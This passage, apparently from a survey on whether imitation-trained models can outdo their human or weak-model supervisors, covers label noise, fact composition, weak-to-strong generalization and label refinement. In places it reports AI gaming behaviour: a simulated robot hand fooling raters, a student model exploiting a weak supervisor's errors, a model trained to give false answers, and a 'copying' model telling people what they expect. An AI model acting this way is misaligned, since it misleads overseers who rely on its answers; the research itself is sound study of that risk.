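| Toxicity | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

REALM made little or no difference on the emotions data, which trained raters of similar quality had labeled. On the other three datasets, it did best in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 points. Its advantage was generally larger when each text had only one label. In that setting, it scored 92.4% on personal attacks, compared with 84.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

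Keeping only the best and worst labellers exaggerated the differences that REALM uses, so the gains might be smaller with an ordinary group. The results also don't show that the model was more accurate than its best labeller, since the labellers' agreement with the reference labels on personal attacks ranged from 9% to 100%.

Ghiasvand and colleagues also simulated three writers, two of whom were right only 10% of the time. REALM's largest gain was on a test with two options per question, where it scored 76% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 26%. This case is rather artificial. Someone who is right 10% of the time on two-option questions does far worse than guessing, so most of the labels were wrong.

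In a more informative test, all three writers were four times as likely to give one particular wrong answer as each of the other wrong answers. With four options, this answer made up about 42% of the labels and the right answer 37%, so a vote would usually have chosen the wrong one. On the OpenBookQA science questions, the largest model scored 57.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 69.0% with REALM and 71.6% when trained on the right answers. Reliability estimates can therefore overcome an error that most writers share. This probably worked because the model had already learned much about the questions in its earlier training, so the accurate writer's answers agreed most with its own.

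### Combining facts from different people

Selection can at best match the answer of the most knowledgeable writer on each question, but a model that combines what different people know could answer questions that none of them can. Cunningham illustrates this with a linear model, in which each feature of a question adds a fixed amount to the answer or subtracts one from it. The rents below are invented for his example.

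| Flat | Monthly rent | Who has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Central, furnished | 1,300 | Anna and Ben |
| Outlying, furnished | 900 | Anna |
| Central, unfurnished | 1,100 | Ben |
| Outlying, unfurnished | 700 | Nobody |

Anna knows that a central location adds 400 to the rent, but she has only seen furnished flats, so she doesn't know what furniture is worth. Ben knows that furniture adds 200, but he has only seen central flats. Neither can work out the rent of an outlying, unfurnished flat. If Anna assumes that furniture makes no difference, she will guess 900, and if Ben assumes the same about location, he will guess 1,100.

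A model trained on everything Anna and Ben have seen can work out both effects and get the right answer, 1,300 − 400 − 200 = 700. Voting or averaging can't produce that answer, because both guesses are too high. The model has an advantage only because it has more information, and Anna could do the same sum if she read Ben's notes. The model's answer also depends on the two effects adding up, so it would be wrong if furniture were worth less in outlying areas.

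The result depends on Anna and Ben writing only about flats they have seen. Cunningham conjectures that if they also wrote down their guesses for the others, the model would learn the average of their beliefs. It would then price the outlying, unfurnished flat at 1,000 and the outlying, furnished flat at 1,100, halfway between the 900 Anna saw and the 1,300 Ben would guess.

Cunningham suggests translation between two languages that no one person speaks as a possible real case, though he knew of no explicit test.

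### The two-hop test

Abreu and colleagues tested whether a language model combines facts in this way. Each simulated writer knew one cluster of fictional facts and made no mistakes. They tested the model on two-hop questions, which require two facts in sequence, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. One writer knew who the screenwriter was, and another knew which award that person had received. The training data had no questions that combined facts from different writers, but it included up to 80,000 two-hop statements where one writer knew both facts.

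The model was a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. It learned the individual facts almost perfectly, so its errors on these questions came mainly from failing to combine them.

| Method | Accuracy on questions no writer could answer |
|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Individual facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
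| Naming the linking person or thing before answering | Over 60% |

Naming the screenwriter first splits the question into two, each of which at least one writer could answer. Abreu and colleagues point out that combining what writers know then becomes a case of selecting from it. More two-hop examples also helped, but they are limited to pairs of facts that a single writer knows.

They offer a theoretical reason to expect better results. Suppose a model prefers the simplest rule that fits its training data. It could memorise every two-hop example separately, or it could store each fact once and learn to look up one after the other. The second rule is simpler if

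number of two-hop examples ≥ number of facts + fixed cost of combining them.

With 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, this should hold unless the fixed cost is very large. But the model got only 34% of the questions right, so a preference for simplicity doesn't seem enough to make a real network combine facts reliably.

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) later found similar failures on a harder test, where the linking person or thing was never the link in any two-hop training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of these questions correctly. They also designed networks that process the input twice and pass the link from the first round to the second. When they trained these networks to predict only the final answer, two of the three versions were almost always right. But when they trained the networks to predict every token,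 as is normal for language models, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the networks still recalled both facts.

Models can struggle to combine facts even when they don't have to recall them from memory. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test where the prompt contains all the information needed. It gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of those others was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. The best models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, were right about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

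According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies of models' internal workings found that a model often retrieves the link correctly, but its later layers don't use it. Writing the link down avoids this because the model can read it as input. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that if developers train a model's hidden intermediate steps directly, it can get close to the accuracy of written reasoning on two-hop questions without writing the steps out.

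Combining facts is harder still when they are in different languages. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that models failed on up to 18% of two-hop questions even though they had answered both parts correctly. Cunningham's argument holds in principle, but a model that has learned two facts from different people may not connect them when it has to answer immediately.

### Better assumptions about the same data

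A model might also learn more than people do from the same observations. Cunningham calls this mechanism "priors", after the assumptions a learner uses to generalise beyond what it has seen. For example, a language model trained on centuries of astronomical records might find a cycle that no astronomer had noticed.

The prompt could affect whether the model's answers reveal that cycle. Cunningham expects a model asked where Venus will be on 16 June to answer as people would, using their mistaken theory. But he expects it to follow the true pattern if it is given the start of a record to complete, such as "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

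This requires text that records events rather than opinions, like the doctors' case notes described earlier. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people because of better priors, but he cites research since the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas beat experts at clinical judgements based on a few measurements.

### Can one answer use everything a model has learned?

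A large model has learned more of Wikipedia, and more programming languages, than any one person. It is less clear how much of this knowledge it can use in a single answer, because training it to imitate people rewards it for writing like one person at a time.

*What kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn*, a speculative forum post, lists several ways a model might imitate many people:

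- It might contain a separate model of each person or group and pick one to suit the prompt. Further training could then do little more than produce a slightly different person.
- It might estimate what kind of person is writing, then switch on only the knowledge and abilities that such a person would have. Further training would again struggle to bring everything together.
- It might have one general store of knowledge and reason about what a particular writer would know. Further training could then set the writer to someone who knows everything.

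These ideas came from less than an hour of work, and the post describes each as probably wrong in detail. They still help to separate two claims. The first is that neither prompting nor further training could ever combine knowledge from different groups of people. That would be surprising, since it would mean the knowledge was stored in pieces that always matched what one group knows. The second claim, that no single prompt can do it, is much more plausible. For example, a model might use some of its knowledge only when a prompt reads as if an American gun-rights activist had written it, and other knowledge only when the prompt reads like a medical journal.

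Karvonen found that one change to a chess model's activations improved its play across thousands of different games, which is some evidence that the model doesn't represent each person entirely separately. But chess skill is close to a single scale, so this may not extend to what doctors and lawyers know. The two-hop experiments suggest that models are better at combining separate facts when they can write down intermediate steps than when they have to answer at once.

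Even a model that can connect two facts needs some reason to consider them together. In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks why models that have memorised so much haven't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He expected a moderately intelligent person with the same knowledge to notice, for example, that a known treatment might cure another condition. The post's author had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked for them, and by 2025 found this less clear. The question is now dated, but discoveries by newer models don't show what imitation alone can achieve if developers also trained those models on signals other than human answers.

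The essay *AI daydreaming* suggests that models lack anything like the background thinking that gives people sudden insights. It proposes a program that repeatedly picks two concepts from a model's memory, has one model look for a connection between them, and has another judge whether the result is valuable. The program would add good ideas to the memory, to be combined with others later.

The essay acknowledges that this would take a lot of computation, because very few pairs would produce a useful idea. Even the 54,500 facts in the experiments of Abreu and colleagues form about 1.5 billion pairs. The judge would also have to recognise a good idea that no person had written down. If it had learned its standards only by copying people, it might reject a correct idea that contradicts a common misconception.

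## Whether a network learns the random errors in its labels

The earlier proofs assume that the model sees unlimited answers to every question. Real training data often has only one answer to a question, and the model may train on it several times. If that answer is wrong, the model gets the lowest possible loss by giving the wrong answer a probability of 1. A model that memorised every answer in such data would have a loss of 0 and would repeat each writer's errors at any temperature, because the data would contain no other answers to outweigh them.

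Most of the evidence on this comes from image classification, where a network learns to sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. The class attached to a picture is its label, and researchers can add errors by changing labels at random.

### Networks can memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave a random label to every picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Nothing in a photograph could then predict its label, so a network could fit the data only by memorising it. A network with 1.6 million parameters still matched every training label. It labelled 9.8% of new photographs correctly, no better than guessing, compared with 86% when the same network was trained on the true labels.

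The network memorised random labels in only a small multiple of the usual training time. The loss was slow to start falling because the labels had no pattern. But each photograph kept the same random label on every pass through the data, and after several passes the network began to fit the labels.

In another experiment, each label had a fixed chance of changing to a random class. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly whatever that chance was, but their error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues conclude that networks learn whatever pattern remains and fit the rest by brute force. A network can therefore reproduce every error in its training set and still label many new photographs correctly.

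The standard precautions against memorising don't prevent a network from learning random labels. These include weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With such precautions in place, a network still matched about 90% of a million random labels on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this shows only that architecture alone doesn't explain why deep networks generalise, not that they can't. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a perfect fit to the data can be harmless.

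### Why patterns come before exceptions

Training changes a network's parameters in whatever direction reduces the loss over many examples. If 1,000 examples follow the same rule, they all push the parameters the same way. Scattered labelling errors push in different directions and largely cancel, so the network learns the rule first. After that, most of the remaining loss comes from the mislabelled examples, and the network can reduce it further only by memorising them.

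A plain linear model shows this most simply. When it trains in small steps, the share of a pattern that it has learned after time t is

1 − e^(−λt),

where λ measures how strongly the pattern shows up in the data. Suppose λ is 1 for the rule and 0.01 for the random errors. At t = 5, the model has learned 99% of the rule and 5% of the errors. At t = 500, it has learned 99% of the errors as well. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) cites work that found the same order in deep linear networks, which have many layers but no non-linear steps between them. They learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and memorise noise late in training.

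In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues looked for the same order in ordinary networks. They trained a network on the same data 100 times, starting from different random parameters each time and stopping after one pass through the data. With real data, the networks consistently got many examples right and others wrong, as one would expect if only some examples fit a simple pattern. When they replaced the pictures with random static, the examples differed in difficulty no more than chance would predict.

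Arpit and colleagues also found that adding more data slowed training on noise much more than training on real pictures. A network has to memorise each new piece of noise separately, while another picture of a 7 mostly repeats what it has already learned about 7s. When they mixed noise into a set of handwritten digits, they needed larger networks to get the best results than they did with clean digits. They suggest that a larger network has room to fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned about real digits, which may be why memorising is often harmless.

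A developer can therefore keep some random errors out of a model by ending training before the model memorises them, though Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that stopping early didn't necessarily help on CIFAR-10. Stopping early can also lose true information, such as someone's birthday, which a network has to memorise just as it would a mistake. And a misconception that many writers share is a pattern, so the network may learn it as early as the truth.

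### Training on mostly wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how many random errors a network can tolerate if the number of correct labels stays the same. In earlier experiments, more errors had also meant fewer correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues instead kept all the correctly labelled pictures and added α randomly labelled pictures for each one. A random label could be correct by luck, so the labels were like the answers of the noisy expert described earlier, who guesses with probability α/(1 + α). With 100 random labels for each clean one, that probability is 0.99.

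They scored each network's most likely answer on new pictures with correct labels. The table gives the results at the highest noise level for each set of pictures.

| Pictures | Random labels per clean label | Correct labels | Labels for each wrong class | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
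| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% |

The ImageNet score is more lenient, since it counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five classes the network rates most likely. Even so, all three networks were far more accurate than their labels. Larger networks were generally less affected by wrong labels. A perceptron, the simplest network in the digits experiment, scored only 40% at the highest noise level.

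The digits experiment reused the same pictures, so each one appeared about 101 times with different labels. The network must have combined labels from many similar pictures, because a separate vote among each picture's labels would pick the right digit only about 16% of the time. In a smaller version of the experiment, results were essentially the same when the random labels went to new pictures instead.

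Rolnick and colleagues found that the amount of clean data a network needed grew slightly faster than in proportion to the noise. With 10 random labels for each clean one, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits. With 50, it needed about 10,000. The network did much worse with less than a critical amount of clean data, and adding more beyond that amount made little difference.

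Simple counting predicts roughly this. With n clean labels, the right answer leads each wrong one by about n votes, while the random votes for each class vary by an amount proportional to √(nα). For the lead to stay the same size relative to this variation, n must grow in proportion to α. The whole training set then grows roughly as α², from 22,000 labels to 510,000 in these two cases.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a matching result for unlimited data in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. If errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, suitable networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the chance of an error is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With four classes, the limit is 75%. Above the limit, the right label would be less common than each wrong one.

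Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favour particular wrong classes. They used 20 random labels for each clean one and gradually made one wrong class more common, until it was as common as the right one. Accuracy on the digits stayed close to what it was with evenly spread errors until the wrong class was nearly as common as the right one. It made little difference whether the favoured class was easy or hard to confuse with the right one.

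The test stopped at a tie between the correct label and a wrong one, so it doesn't show what happens when a wrong label is the most common. The errors also depended only on a picture's class, not on the picture itself, whereas people make more mistakes on ambiguous pictures. If most people read a badly written 1 as a 7, the wrong label is the most common one for that picture, even if people label most 1s correctly.

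### What the result says about flawed human labels

AI safety researchers disagree about what this experiment means for systems trained on human judgements. Some take it as evidence that flawed labels do little harm. They argue that if a network can learn to recognise digits from 20 noisy labels for each correct one, biased human ratings should make a future AI system slightly worse rather than disastrous.

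The opposing argument is that the result follows from scoring only the network's top answer. Suppose people label 20% of 1s as 7s. A network trained on these labels should learn to give 7 a probability of about 20% when it sees a 1. Its top answer for a 1 would still always be right, so the score doesn't reflect the error the network has learned. The score would collapse only once more than half of the labels were wrong. On this account, the experiment gives no reason to think a network would avoid mistakes that most people make.

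This explains why label errors that favoured one wrong class did little harm until that class was nearly as common as the right one. By the same reasoning, accuracy should have stayed level until then, but it fell much sooner. On ImageNet, with five random labels for each clean one, the correct label was still about 200 times as common as any wrong one. A network that copied those frequencies perfectly would rank the correct class first for every picture, but the trained network ranked it in the top five for only 70% of them.

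Limited training is the likeliest reason for the early fall. A network learns from small batches of examples, and in each batch the random labels push its parameters in directions that don't fully cancel. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made a network more resistant to noise. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by training on clean labels with the loss

−log p̂(right class) − α × (average of log p̂ over all classes).

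The second part represents the random labels, whose effects now balance exactly. With this loss, accuracy on the digits didn't fall as α increased. So the early fall in accuracy seems to come from the randomness of a finite set of labels, while the sudden failure near a tie comes from the labels' frequencies. The simulation is weaker evidence about ImageNet because it used only a small network on handwritten digits.

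The optimistic reading is therefore right about scattered errors, given enough clean data, but the experiment doesn't support extending it to errors that point the same way. Label-noise experiments also don't test for a problem that arises with ratings. A system trained to earn high ratings can move towards outputs that people overrate, while a classifier has to label whatever pictures it gets. In a well-known case, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it looked to the human raters as if it were grasping the ball.

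### Fine-tuning a language model on false answers

Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, tested how false answers in fine-tuning data affect language models. The training set had about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, reasoning and programming. For each question, ChatGPT wrote an explanation of the correct answer and a false explanation of a wrong answer, usually a randomly chosen option. Cho then fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2 on versions of the set with different shares of false answers. The table shows the results for LLaMA 2, including its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question.

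| False answers in the fine-tuning data | Average over all benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.2% | 55.1% |
| 0% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| 25% | 55.8% | 54.4% |
| 50% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| 75% | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| 100% | 45.7% | 19.7% |

When 75% of the answers to four-option questions are false and the errors are random, each option is equally likely to be given as the answer. The answers then carry no information about which option is right, yet the model still scored 49% on MMLU. Before fine-tuning, it had presumably learned most of what MMLU tests, and training on these answers didn't remove that knowledge. Rolnick's networks, by contrast, had to learn everything from the noisy labels.

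With 100% false answers, the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The wrong answers were still chosen at random, but the right answer never appeared, which gave the model a consistent pattern to learn. To score below chance, a model has to use some information about which answer is right. Cho describes this as learning to lie. More simply, the model learned to avoid the answer it would otherwise have given. When asked which planet humans live on, it chose the Sun and explained that the Sun provides heat and light to the Earth.

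The effect varied a lot between tests and models. LLaMA 1 fell only to 26% on MMLU, about the level of guessing. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense with two options, LLaMA 2 scored 67.0% when none of its training answers were false and 62.4% when all of them were, even though the training set included questions from WinoGrande's own data. It is unclear why the model didn't learn to reverse its answers there. Further training on correct answers restored most, but not all, of the performance of the LLaMA 2 model trained only on false ones.

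Smaller shares of false answers also did measurable harm. When a quarter of the answers were false, the MMLU score fell by 3 points, to slightly below that of the model without fine-tuning. Some of this loss may come from having fewer correct answers, because each false answer replaced a true one.

### When one slip changes every later step

Unlike a single label, a worked solution has many steps, and a slip in one can spoil all the steps after it. If an expert has a 5% chance of a slip at each step, about 8% of their 50-step solutions contain no slip, compared with about one in 28,500 of their 200-step solutions. A model trained on these solutions therefore sees few examples of correct later steps.

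Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analyse how much this matters. At each step, their noisy expert takes the action of an ideal expert with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes one from some distribution of errors. The model is supposed to do as well as the ideal expert, although it can learn only from the noisy one. It can do this in two ways:

- **Copying recorded solutions:** the noisy expert writes complete solutions, and the model learns to reproduce them.
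- **Asking about its own attempts:** the model writes a solution, and the noisy expert gives the step that it would take next at each point.

Let H be the number of steps, |Π| the number of possible models to choose from and ε the allowed shortfall from the ideal expert. Leaving out constant factors, and with errors of a suitable kind, copying can require as many as

log|Π| / [ε (1 − η)^(H+2)]

recorded solutions. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method of learning from fixed recordings can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. If the model can ask about its own attempts, it needs at most about

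H² log|Π| / [ε² (1 − η)²].

With a 5% error rate, going from 50 steps to 200 multiplies the first number by about 2,200 and the second by 16. These results assume that the learner knows the error rate and the distribution of the errors. If the expert makes no slips, copying is in theory as good as any method, and the number of solutions needed doesn't grow with their length.

Having the expert advise on the model's own attempts helps because it stops the expert's slips from building up. Once the model can do the first 19 steps correctly, the expert can advise on the 20th from a correct starting point. That advice is still wrong 5% of the time, but the model can learn the most common advice and follow it. In recorded solutions, by contrast, the expert's 20th step often follows an earlier slip.

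In one case, the number of attempts needed doesn't depend on the number of steps at all, even if the learner doesn't know how the expert goes wrong. The ideal expert must always take the same step in a given situation, and no single error may account for more than a fraction ρ of the slips at any step. The condition is then

η(1 + ρ) < 1,

which is the same as 1 − η > ηρ. It guarantees that at every step the right action is more common than any single wrong one. That is also what a vote requires, so a mistake that most experts make at the same step would still survive.

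Sriraman and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. A small transformer had to add 31 numbers from 0 to 6, writing the running total at each step as its remainder after division by 7. Its teacher had a 20% chance of replacing each total with a random number, and after the first wrong total, all its later ones were random. Only about 0.3% of the teacher's solutions contained no errors. A model trained to copy 3 million of the teacher's solutions failed to learn the task.

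On-policy distillation, the standard method for training a model on its own attempts, also failed. It samples the attempts at temperature 1, which added mistakes of the model's own, and after those mistakes the teacher's advice was random. The model reached perfect accuracy when it instead wrote its attempts by choosing the most likely token each time, a method Sriraman and colleagues call NAIL. Randomness in the attempts did serious harm only when there was a lot of it.

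The artificial teacher is a harder test than a person would be, because people sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. Copying worked better when the sums were shorter and there were fewer errors, and in some cases a little noise improved it.

In a second test, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters taught one with 270 million to solve school mathematics problems. At temperature 1, the teacher solved 59.9% of the test problems. At temperature 4, its answers often turned into random characters and it solved none. The smaller model solved 9.1% before training. Learning from the noisy teacher lowered that score with copying or the standard method, but raised it with NAIL. The paper's main text says that only one of two versions of NAIL was effective, while an appendix says that both were.

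A model can thus learn something from a teacher that gets every answer wrong, if the teacher's individual steps still carry some information. However, both teachers were programs with artificial noise, and they could suggest next steps for hundreds of thousands of the model's attempts. Using human teachers would mean paying people to suggest the next step at many points in each attempt, and the text people have already written doesn't contain those suggestions.

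## What a stronger model copies from a weaker supervisor

Even when a model could answer more accurately than the people it copies, imitation training can keep it from doing so. In 2021 Christiano explained why by comparing two models that the same training could produce: a truthful model, which gives its own best answer to each question, and a copying model, which gives the answer it predicts a person would give.

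In Christiano's example, the training data consists of videos, questions about what happens after each video ends, and people's answers. A truthful model and a model that copies people's answers give the same answer whenever the people are right. But suppose someone is secretly blackmailing Alice, and both models can infer this from the video while the people can't. When the question is whether anyone is blackmailing her, the truthful model answers yes and the copying model answers no. The answer in the data is also no, so the copying model has the lower loss.

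The copying model and the truthful model differ only on questions that people get wrong, and on those questions the copying model fits the data better. Christiano concluded that if developers keep collecting answers without correcting the mistakes, training will eventually produce the copying model, however strongly the network favoured the truthful one at the start. This applies to predictable mistakes. If people err at random, even the copying model's most likely answer is the right one.

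### Which model is simpler?

With limited data, the outcome also depends on which model is easier for a network to learn. Christiano measured this by the length in bits of each model's shortest description, using invented figures. Both models need the same knowledge of the world, which takes a trillion bits. The truthful model also needs 10,000 bits of rules for putting that knowledge into words. The copying model doesn't need these rules, because its knowledge of the world already includes how people talk. It needs only another 1,000 bits to pick out the people who write the training answers, so by this measure it is easier to learn.

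The truthful model could have the advantage if the network knows little about its supervisors, since copying them would then require learning their mistakes from scratch. But enough mistakes in the training data can cancel this advantage. Suppose the truthful model is 9,000 bits simpler, and gives a probability of 1% to each wrong answer that the copying model predicts with certainty. Encoding each of these answers takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 more bits with the truthful model than with the copying model, so fewer than 1,400 of them would cancel the 9,000-bit advantage.

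As a remedy, Christiano proposed training one network to give both kinds of answer and requiring the answers to agree on questions that people answer reliably. The rules for truthful answers would then provide a lot of information about how people use language, which would save about as many bits as the rules take to specify. At best, this makes the two models equally simple. To favour the truthful one, developers would add questions that ordinary labellers get wrong but that can be answered correctly with more care, for example by using extra cameras or consulting many people.

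A network could learn to copy the careful process, so the plan works only if that process is harder to predict than ordinary labellers are. Christiano described the plan as a work in progress and doubted that its details would hold up.

### Small models as supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for this kind of copying in experiments at OpenAI. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one as its student:

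1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune the large model on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing in pretraining as the smallest. When a student becomes more accurate than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization. They measure it by the performance gap recovered:

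(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

A student's score is the share of the accuracy gap it recovers, from 0% if it does no better than its supervisor to 100% if it does as well as it would with correct labels. In one experiment with photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student used a newer network that had learned from unlabelled pictures. It reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so it recovered (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6) = 41.5% of the gap.

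The main experiments covered three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 existing tests turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred, so the labels treated as correct were human judgements.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
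|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, explained below |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | A chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the responses without the preferences, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

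Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but they usually fell well short of what they could do with correct labels. In chess, larger students with the same supervisor closed a smaller share of the gap between the supervisor's performance and their own with correct labels. Fine-tuning on labels from much weaker supervisors made some students solve fewer puzzles than before.

### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

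The confidence loss changes the answer that training pushes the student towards. For a yes-or-no question, the new target is

(1 − α) × (supervisor's probability of yes) + α × (student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1).

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own answer, rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.8 while the student leans towards no. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.8. With α at 0.75 and the student's no counted as 0, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training strengthens the student's own answer.

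With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students, which presumably had less knowledge of their own. The method also makes a student more confident in its first answer when that answer is wrong.

The method also uses the share of answers that are yes, which developers won't always know. Burns and colleagues had balanced each task so that half the answers were yes, and they rounded the student's answers so that half of each batch were yes. They note that this is practical only for questions with a few possible answers. The rounding made little difference on most tasks but a significant difference on a few.

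### How much of the error is copied?

With ordinary fine-tuning, students often agreed with their supervisors on more questions than the supervisors got right, so they must have repeated some of the supervisors' mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and its student agrees with it on 75%, the student must have repeated the supervisor's mistakes on at least 15% of all questions.

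Students also copied more as training went on. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

One participant in an online discussion of the paper estimated how much of a student's error came from copying. Reading approximate values from the charts, they assumed a supervisor that is right 60% of the time, and a student that agrees with 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The student's error rate is then

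0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.06 + 0.28 = 0.34.

The participant attributed 28 of these 34 points to copying. The arithmetic is right, but copying could explain at most 28 points. If a student and its supervisor both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must have given the same answer, even if the student never saw the supervisor's labels. Another participant objected that two models tend to fail on the same hard questions even without copying.

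A better test is to compare the student with the same model trained on correct labels. Models trained that way averaged 82% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks. If that figure applied here, the student would be wrong 18% of the time with correct labels and 34% of the time with weak ones, so the weak labels would account for about 16 of the 34 points. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sets of models and tasks, but it suggests that copying caused much of the student's error, though less than half.

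Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, since a larger model has more capacity to learn those mistakes. Some of the trend must come from larger models making fewer errors of their own. But we would also expect it if GPT-4 had learned a great deal about the tasks in pretraining and very little about the mistakes of small models.

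A student's activations may also contain more accurate information than its answers show. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear probe on each student's activations. The probe was right 72% of the time on a model without fine-tuning and 78% on a model fine-tuned on weak labels, noticeably better than the fine-tuned model's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to recover from the activations, even though the model's own answers repeated some of the flaws.

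### When the mistakes are easy to copy

The results were much worse when Burns and colleagues made copying easy. They added the supervisor's answer to each question and asked the student what it thought, so the student could match its training labels by repeating that answer. On average, the student recovered 0.2% of the gap with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% with the confidence loss, compared with about 20% and 80% on the original questions.

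In another experiment, Burns and colleagues compared mistakes that a student can copy with those it can't. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of a language model reading science questions. The supervisor saw only some of the activations and the student saw them all, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it did little better than the supervisor. When the labels instead had the same number of errors placed at random, the student was far more accurate than its labels, as in the label-noise experiments described earlier.

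They then combined the two by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that saw 300 activations. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor was without the added errors. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

The kind of mistake also mattered a lot for full language models. In one version of the experiment, Burns and colleagues put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, and the students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a small model's mistakes. The share of wrong labels was the same in each case, so a supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't predict its student's accuracy.

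Training only on questions that the supervisor can answer reliably can avoid teaching mistakes. But Christiano's two models agree on these questions, so the data fits both. In chess, fine-tuning models on correct answers to easy puzzles improved their average performance across all puzzles, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

### Unreliable demonstrations

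*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) extended these experiments to written answers. Small models wrote database queries, solutions to school mathematics problems and responses to general instructions, and larger models with 7 or 70 billion parameters learned from them. In all four combinations of models and tasks, the larger model's answers were better than the ones it had learned from, but much worse than those of the same model trained on correct answers.

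Developers usually follow this kind of fine-tuning with training on preferences, for which Ye and colleagues used direct preference optimization. When another small, unreliable model supervised this step by choosing between the student's responses, the student improved little or not at all, and sometimes got worse. On the mathematics problems, the student reached 32% accuracy after one round using all the supervisor's choices, and 36% using only the 15% that the supervisor was most confident about.

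According to Ye and colleagues, the method failed because a student that has learned many mistakes has to change a lot to correct them, but if it changes a lot to satisfy an unreliable supervisor, it learns to exploit the supervisor's errors. The method has a setting that limits how far the student can move from its starting point. The student exploited the supervisor's errors when this limit was loose and kept its original mistakes when it was tight. When the choices between responses were always correct, the same method worked well, particularly with a loose limit.

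Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the supervisor's choices to correct the training data:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train one model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the other half, since it may have memorised the mistakes in its own.
3. Ask the supervisor to choose between the old and new answers.
4. Replace the old answers where the supervisor is most confident that the new ones are better, up to 15% of the data.
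5. Train a fresh model on the revised data, and repeat.

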